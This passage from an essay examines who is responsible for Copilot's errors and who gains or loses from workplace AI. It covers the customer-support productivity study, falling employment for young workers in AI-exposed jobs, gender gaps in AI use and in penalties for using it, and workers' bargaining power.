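Microsoft replies that responsible AI is "a shared responsibility across the AI value chain", so customers' duties don't cancel its own. One of its published principles is that people should be accountable for AI systems, and the company asks its designers how they can create oversight that makes this possible. It also investigates reported problems. In 2025 its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases.

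The reply is convincing for security flaws and serious harms, where Microsoft has reviews, staff and procedures. It is weaker for everyday errors, because Microsoft can meet much of its duty by publishing a card that describes the product's limits to customers. A warning to check the output is useful, but it leaves the checking to the user.

Teevan's wording allows for a fairer division of responsibility, since the people who build Copilot are humans too. But she was speaking to human-resources leaders about their organizations, and no remark by her has turned up about what Microsoft owes a customer when Copilot gets something wrong. One reasonable approach is to hold responsible whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake. An employee who forwards an invented quotation without opening the cited file should answer for it, unless her manager gave her ten minutes to check 40 pages,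 in which case the manager should. If Copilot regularly attributes one speaker's promises to another, Microsoft should answer for it, because users can't fix the product by being careful.

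## Who gains from AI at work, and who is left behind?

New employees may gain the most from using Copilot, though they may also be the least able to catch its mistakes. In its account of Teevan's 2024 talk, MIT Sloan mentions a study in which generative AI helped the least experienced workers most and brought them up to the level of colleagues who had been there longer.

MIT Sloan's description of the unnamed study fits *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied a company that gradually gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI. *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024) puts the average productivity gain at 14%. Novices and low-skilled agents gained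 34%, while the most skilled gained almost nothing. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

The assistant probably worked by spreading good habits, since novices who used it began to write more like the best agents. Experts have less to learn from such a tool, and it may get in their way. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved conversations with customers but didn't resolve more of their problems, and that it disrupted top performers' work.

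### Fewer first jobs

In the Microsoft summary of the latest New Future of Work report, Teevan and her co-signers write that the benefits of AI are "not evenly distributed". They say that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to similar but less exposed jobs. A job is exposed if a language model could do or speed up many of its tasks. Customer service is a standard example, so employment among novices seems to be lagging in the occupation where AI helped them most.

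Both findings can be true. Suppose a help desk has 12 novice agents who each resolve 20 problems a day. An AI assistant raises that to 24 each, so ten agents can now do the work of 12. When two agents leave for other jobs, the manager doesn't replace them. A study of the remaining ten would show that AI had made them better at their jobs, but it wouldn't include the two people she would otherwise have hired.

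The number of jobs doesn't have to fall. If faster support lets the company take on more customers, and they bring in 288 problems a day, it still needs 12 agents. *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2025* (Butler, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived because banks gave them other work.

Companies haven't hired more novices, even though novices are cheaper and AI may help them match experienced staff. Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues, who produced the employment figures, suggest this is because graduates mostly bring knowledge already written down in textbooks and procedures, which a language model can also supply. Experienced workers have learned things through practice that are harder to copy. This advantage may not last, because the customer-support assistant seems to have passed on some of the best agents'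 practical know-how too.

Teevan and her co-signers worry that automating the jobs where people learn may weaken expertise in the long run. This is an externality similar to those Teevan describes between colleagues. A company can save money by hiring seniors trained elsewhere instead of training juniors, but if every company does this, there will eventually be too few seniors to hire.

### Is AI to blame?

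Rebecca Janssen, one of the report's editors, is more cautious than the summary. Janssen called the overall effects on the labour market "modest" in *Steering AI toward the work future we want*, the Microsoft Research podcast episode that Teevan hosted. She said AI may be affecting early-career workers in particular, but that "we still need more time and evidence" to blame AI rather than wider economic trends. Teevan asked whether the broader effect was missing or slow to appear. "I think it's probably both," Janssen said, and added that organizations need time to adapt.

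The figures have also changed several times. The report gives a relative fall of about 13%, while the summary gives 16%. Both come from the same study of records from ADP, a US payroll company. The first version used data up to July 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised the estimate to 16% in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* after adding two more months of data.

In the newest version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find a gap of 19%, using data up to June 2026 on between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. For every 100 young people in the more exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, compared with 110 in the less exposed jobs. The gap is 19% because 89 is 19% below the 110 that the more exposed jobs would have reached had they kept pace. Employment of young people in those jobs fell by 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

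By the new measure, the gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% about a year later. The earlier figures of 13% and 16% aren't directly comparable with the 19%, because they adjusted for changes at each firm and the new measure doesn't.

The new data weaken one rival explanation, that companies hired fewer juniors because borrowing had become expensive. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, and it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

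Other doubts remain. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that their firm-adjusted estimates, the kind behind the 13% and 16% figures, now depend more on how they set up the analysis. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Janssen's caution still holds, although the economy alone is a less convincing explanation than it was a year ago.

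Most workers have seen no such loss. Total employment in the payroll sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI.

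That is reassuring about layoffs, but we can learn little from it about hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap among young workers comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than more departures. Graduates who can't find work haven't lost a job to AI, and they may never learn why employers rejected them.

### Who uses AI

People can also miss out because they don't use AI. In a survey of business leaders that Butler and colleagues cite, use and confidence were highest in IT and procurement departments and lowest in marketing, sales and operations. The leading industries were technology and telecoms, professional services, and finance. The business leaders were describing whole departments and may not know how much their staff use AI.

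In a large US survey from 2024, 29.1% of men and 23.5% of women used generative AI for work. Among consumer users of ChatGPT, more than 80% had male first names in early 2023, but that gap has since disappeared. The gap at work may also have closed since 2024, and Janssen said on the podcast that she didn't know its current size. Teevan and her co-signers say it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the jobs men and women do, their comfort with new tools or something else.

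Rich countries still use AI most, but use is growing fastest in low- and middle-income countries. Language is one obstacle. In Africa and Asia, people chat with AI in English far more often than the number of English speakers there would suggest. According to the summary, they switch to English to get reliable results when a model handles their own language badly. They must then check the answer in a second language, which makes mistakes easier to miss.

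Better models for more languages would help, but developers first need to know where the current ones fail. A project called Samiksha is building tests for Indian languages. Civil society organizations advise on what to test, and local data workers write the questions and add cultural context.

The summary's claim that who uses AI, and how, "will determine who benefits" is too strong if it means that more use always brings more benefit. When asked which misconception she would like to retire, Janssen chose "The more you use AI, the more productive you are." A department that doesn't use AI may be missing out, or it may have tried AI and found that checking the output took too long.

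### The same work, rated lower

Some people may avoid AI, or hide their use of it, because colleagues would think less of them. In research that Butler and colleagues review, people who use AI often come across as lazier, less competent and less trustworthy. Disclosing AI use can itself reduce trust, which complicates Teevan's advice to be open about it.

The penalty for using AI may be larger for women. In an experiment by Gai and colleagues, evaluators reviewed identical code and rated software engineers as less competent when they believed the engineers had used AI, by 6% for men and 13% for women. On the podcast, Butler described what seems to be the same experiment, but she said the evaluators reviewed writing.

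Other researchers have found different patterns. Reif and colleagues found no gender difference in experiments across several types of occupation. Kadoma and colleagues found that people more often suspected male and East Asian freelancers of using AI, and marked them down for it. The evidence that people are penalized for using AI is therefore stronger than the evidence about who is penalized most.

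Managers who have used AI themselves tend to judge AI-assisted work more fairly, so the problem may shrink as more of them try it. In the meantime, a company could have reviewers score code before they learn who wrote it or whether AI helped. Teevan's "safe space" for admitting AI use won't protect employees much if they lose promotions for being open about it.

### What Teevan and her colleagues propose

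Teevan mostly advises organizations to give people room to experiment. She told UNLEASH that children learn by playing because "it's joyful", and that organizations should let people "step back, play, have joy, and try things out". She thinks this will bring better results than "intense pressure to just get things done". Managers can help by using AI openly. GeekWire reports a Microsoft study of 1,800 workers in which the value employees reported getting from AI was 17 points higher when their managers did so. But managers may also be more likely to use AI openly in teams where it is already useful.

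The texts she co-signed or helped edit add several remedies. The summary calls for investment in infrastructure and in models that work in more languages, and for training people to check AI's output and keep responsibility for final decisions. But training has limits. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-technical workers could do technical tasks with AI, but could no longer do them once they lost access. The workers had not learned to do the tasks themselves, and an employer can withdraw the tool.

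Another proposal is to involve workers in designing the technology. The report cites research going back to the 1930s suggesting that this makes productivity gains last longer and improves job satisfaction. In the report's example, tracking what employees do on their computers can raise output for a while but often increases stress and erodes trust. Workers cope better when they help decide what the company measures and how it uses the data.

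The most ambitious remedy is augmentation, which means using AI to extend what people can do instead of replacing them. Butler said she has put the same diagram in the report three years running to make the point that augmentation offers far more opportunities than automation.

Augmentation doesn't guarantee jobs, though. The AI assistant augmented the help desk's agents, but the company still needed two fewer of them. Elsewhere in the report, Butler and colleagues accept that nobody can predict employment or wages from whether AI automates a task or assists with it alone, because they also depend on how companies reorganize jobs and on demand for the extra output. In the payroll data, employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers, but experienced workers benefit most, and a graduate looking for her first job may gain little.

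### Pay, staffing and bargaining power

These remedies would help more people use AI well, but they would have much less effect on who gets the money it saves. The help desk now saves two salaries, which the company could use to raise the other agents' pay, shorten their hours, cut prices or increase profits. It could instead keep all 12 agents and let each spend more time on difficult customers. Better training would increase the saving without giving the agents any say in how the company uses it.

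Customer-support agents who help design an AI assistant may still have no say in decisions that affect their jobs. They could help build an excellent assistant and then learn that the company had stopped hiring. In the customer-support study, the best agents saw little improvement in their own productivity, even though the assistant spread their methods to everyone else. A company could pay them for that contribution, but the remedies don't include such payment.

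Teevan has said little in public about job losses. In June 2025 the training company Section advertised an online event with her and the marketing professor Scott Galloway. Section's *AI and the Future of Work* (2025) lists "Are most of us going to lose our jobs to AI?" among the questions, but no account of her answer was found. Microsoft cut about 6,000 jobs in May 2025 and about 9,000 more in July, and no remark by Teevan about those layoffs was found either.

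Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute has linked Microsoft's layoffs to AI. He argues that big technology companies are making "quiet AI layoffs", cutting jobs because they expect AI to reduce their need for staff but presenting the cuts as restructuring. He notes that one round of cuts at Microsoft largely spared customer-facing roles, and that Nadella had said AI wrote up to 30% of the code on some projects. Roetzer is guessing at motives, and Microsoft, which is spending heavily on data centres, has other reasons to cut costs.

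Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has been more outspoken than Teevan. In an interview, he seemed to predict that many white-collar jobs would disappear within 18 months. He later explained that he had meant tasks. "So that does not mean jobs," he said, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*. The distinction is correct but not very comforting, since the help desk also automated only tasks and ended up with two fewer jobs.

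Brynjolfsson's page in the report by Butler and colleagues summarizes his fuller argument about sharing the gains. He argues that workers can demand a share of what a company earns because the company needs them. They keep that power if AI makes them more productive but still needs them. If AI copies what they do, the company can refuse their demands and use the machine, and wealth and political power pass to whoever owns the machines. He calls this danger the "Turing Trap". He also argues that good intentions won't be enough, because executives, engineers and policymakers currently have too much incentive to automate.

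This explains why augmentation matters for pay as well as for job satisfaction. But employers still largely decide whether to use AI for augmentation or automation, and the workers most affected often have little influence over that decision. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, told the podcast Your Undivided Attention that the sectors most exposed to AI have "the lowest union density across the entire economy". In 2023 Microsoft announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, that included a framework for remaining neutral when workers try to organize.

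Hollywood's screenwriters show what workers can win when they have a union. Their 2023 contract sets a minimum number of writers for many television series and bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Help-desk agents could ask for a minimum number of trainees each year, or for a share of the savings as higher pay. But the screenwriters won their terms after a 148-day strike, and most help-desk agents have no union to organize a strike.
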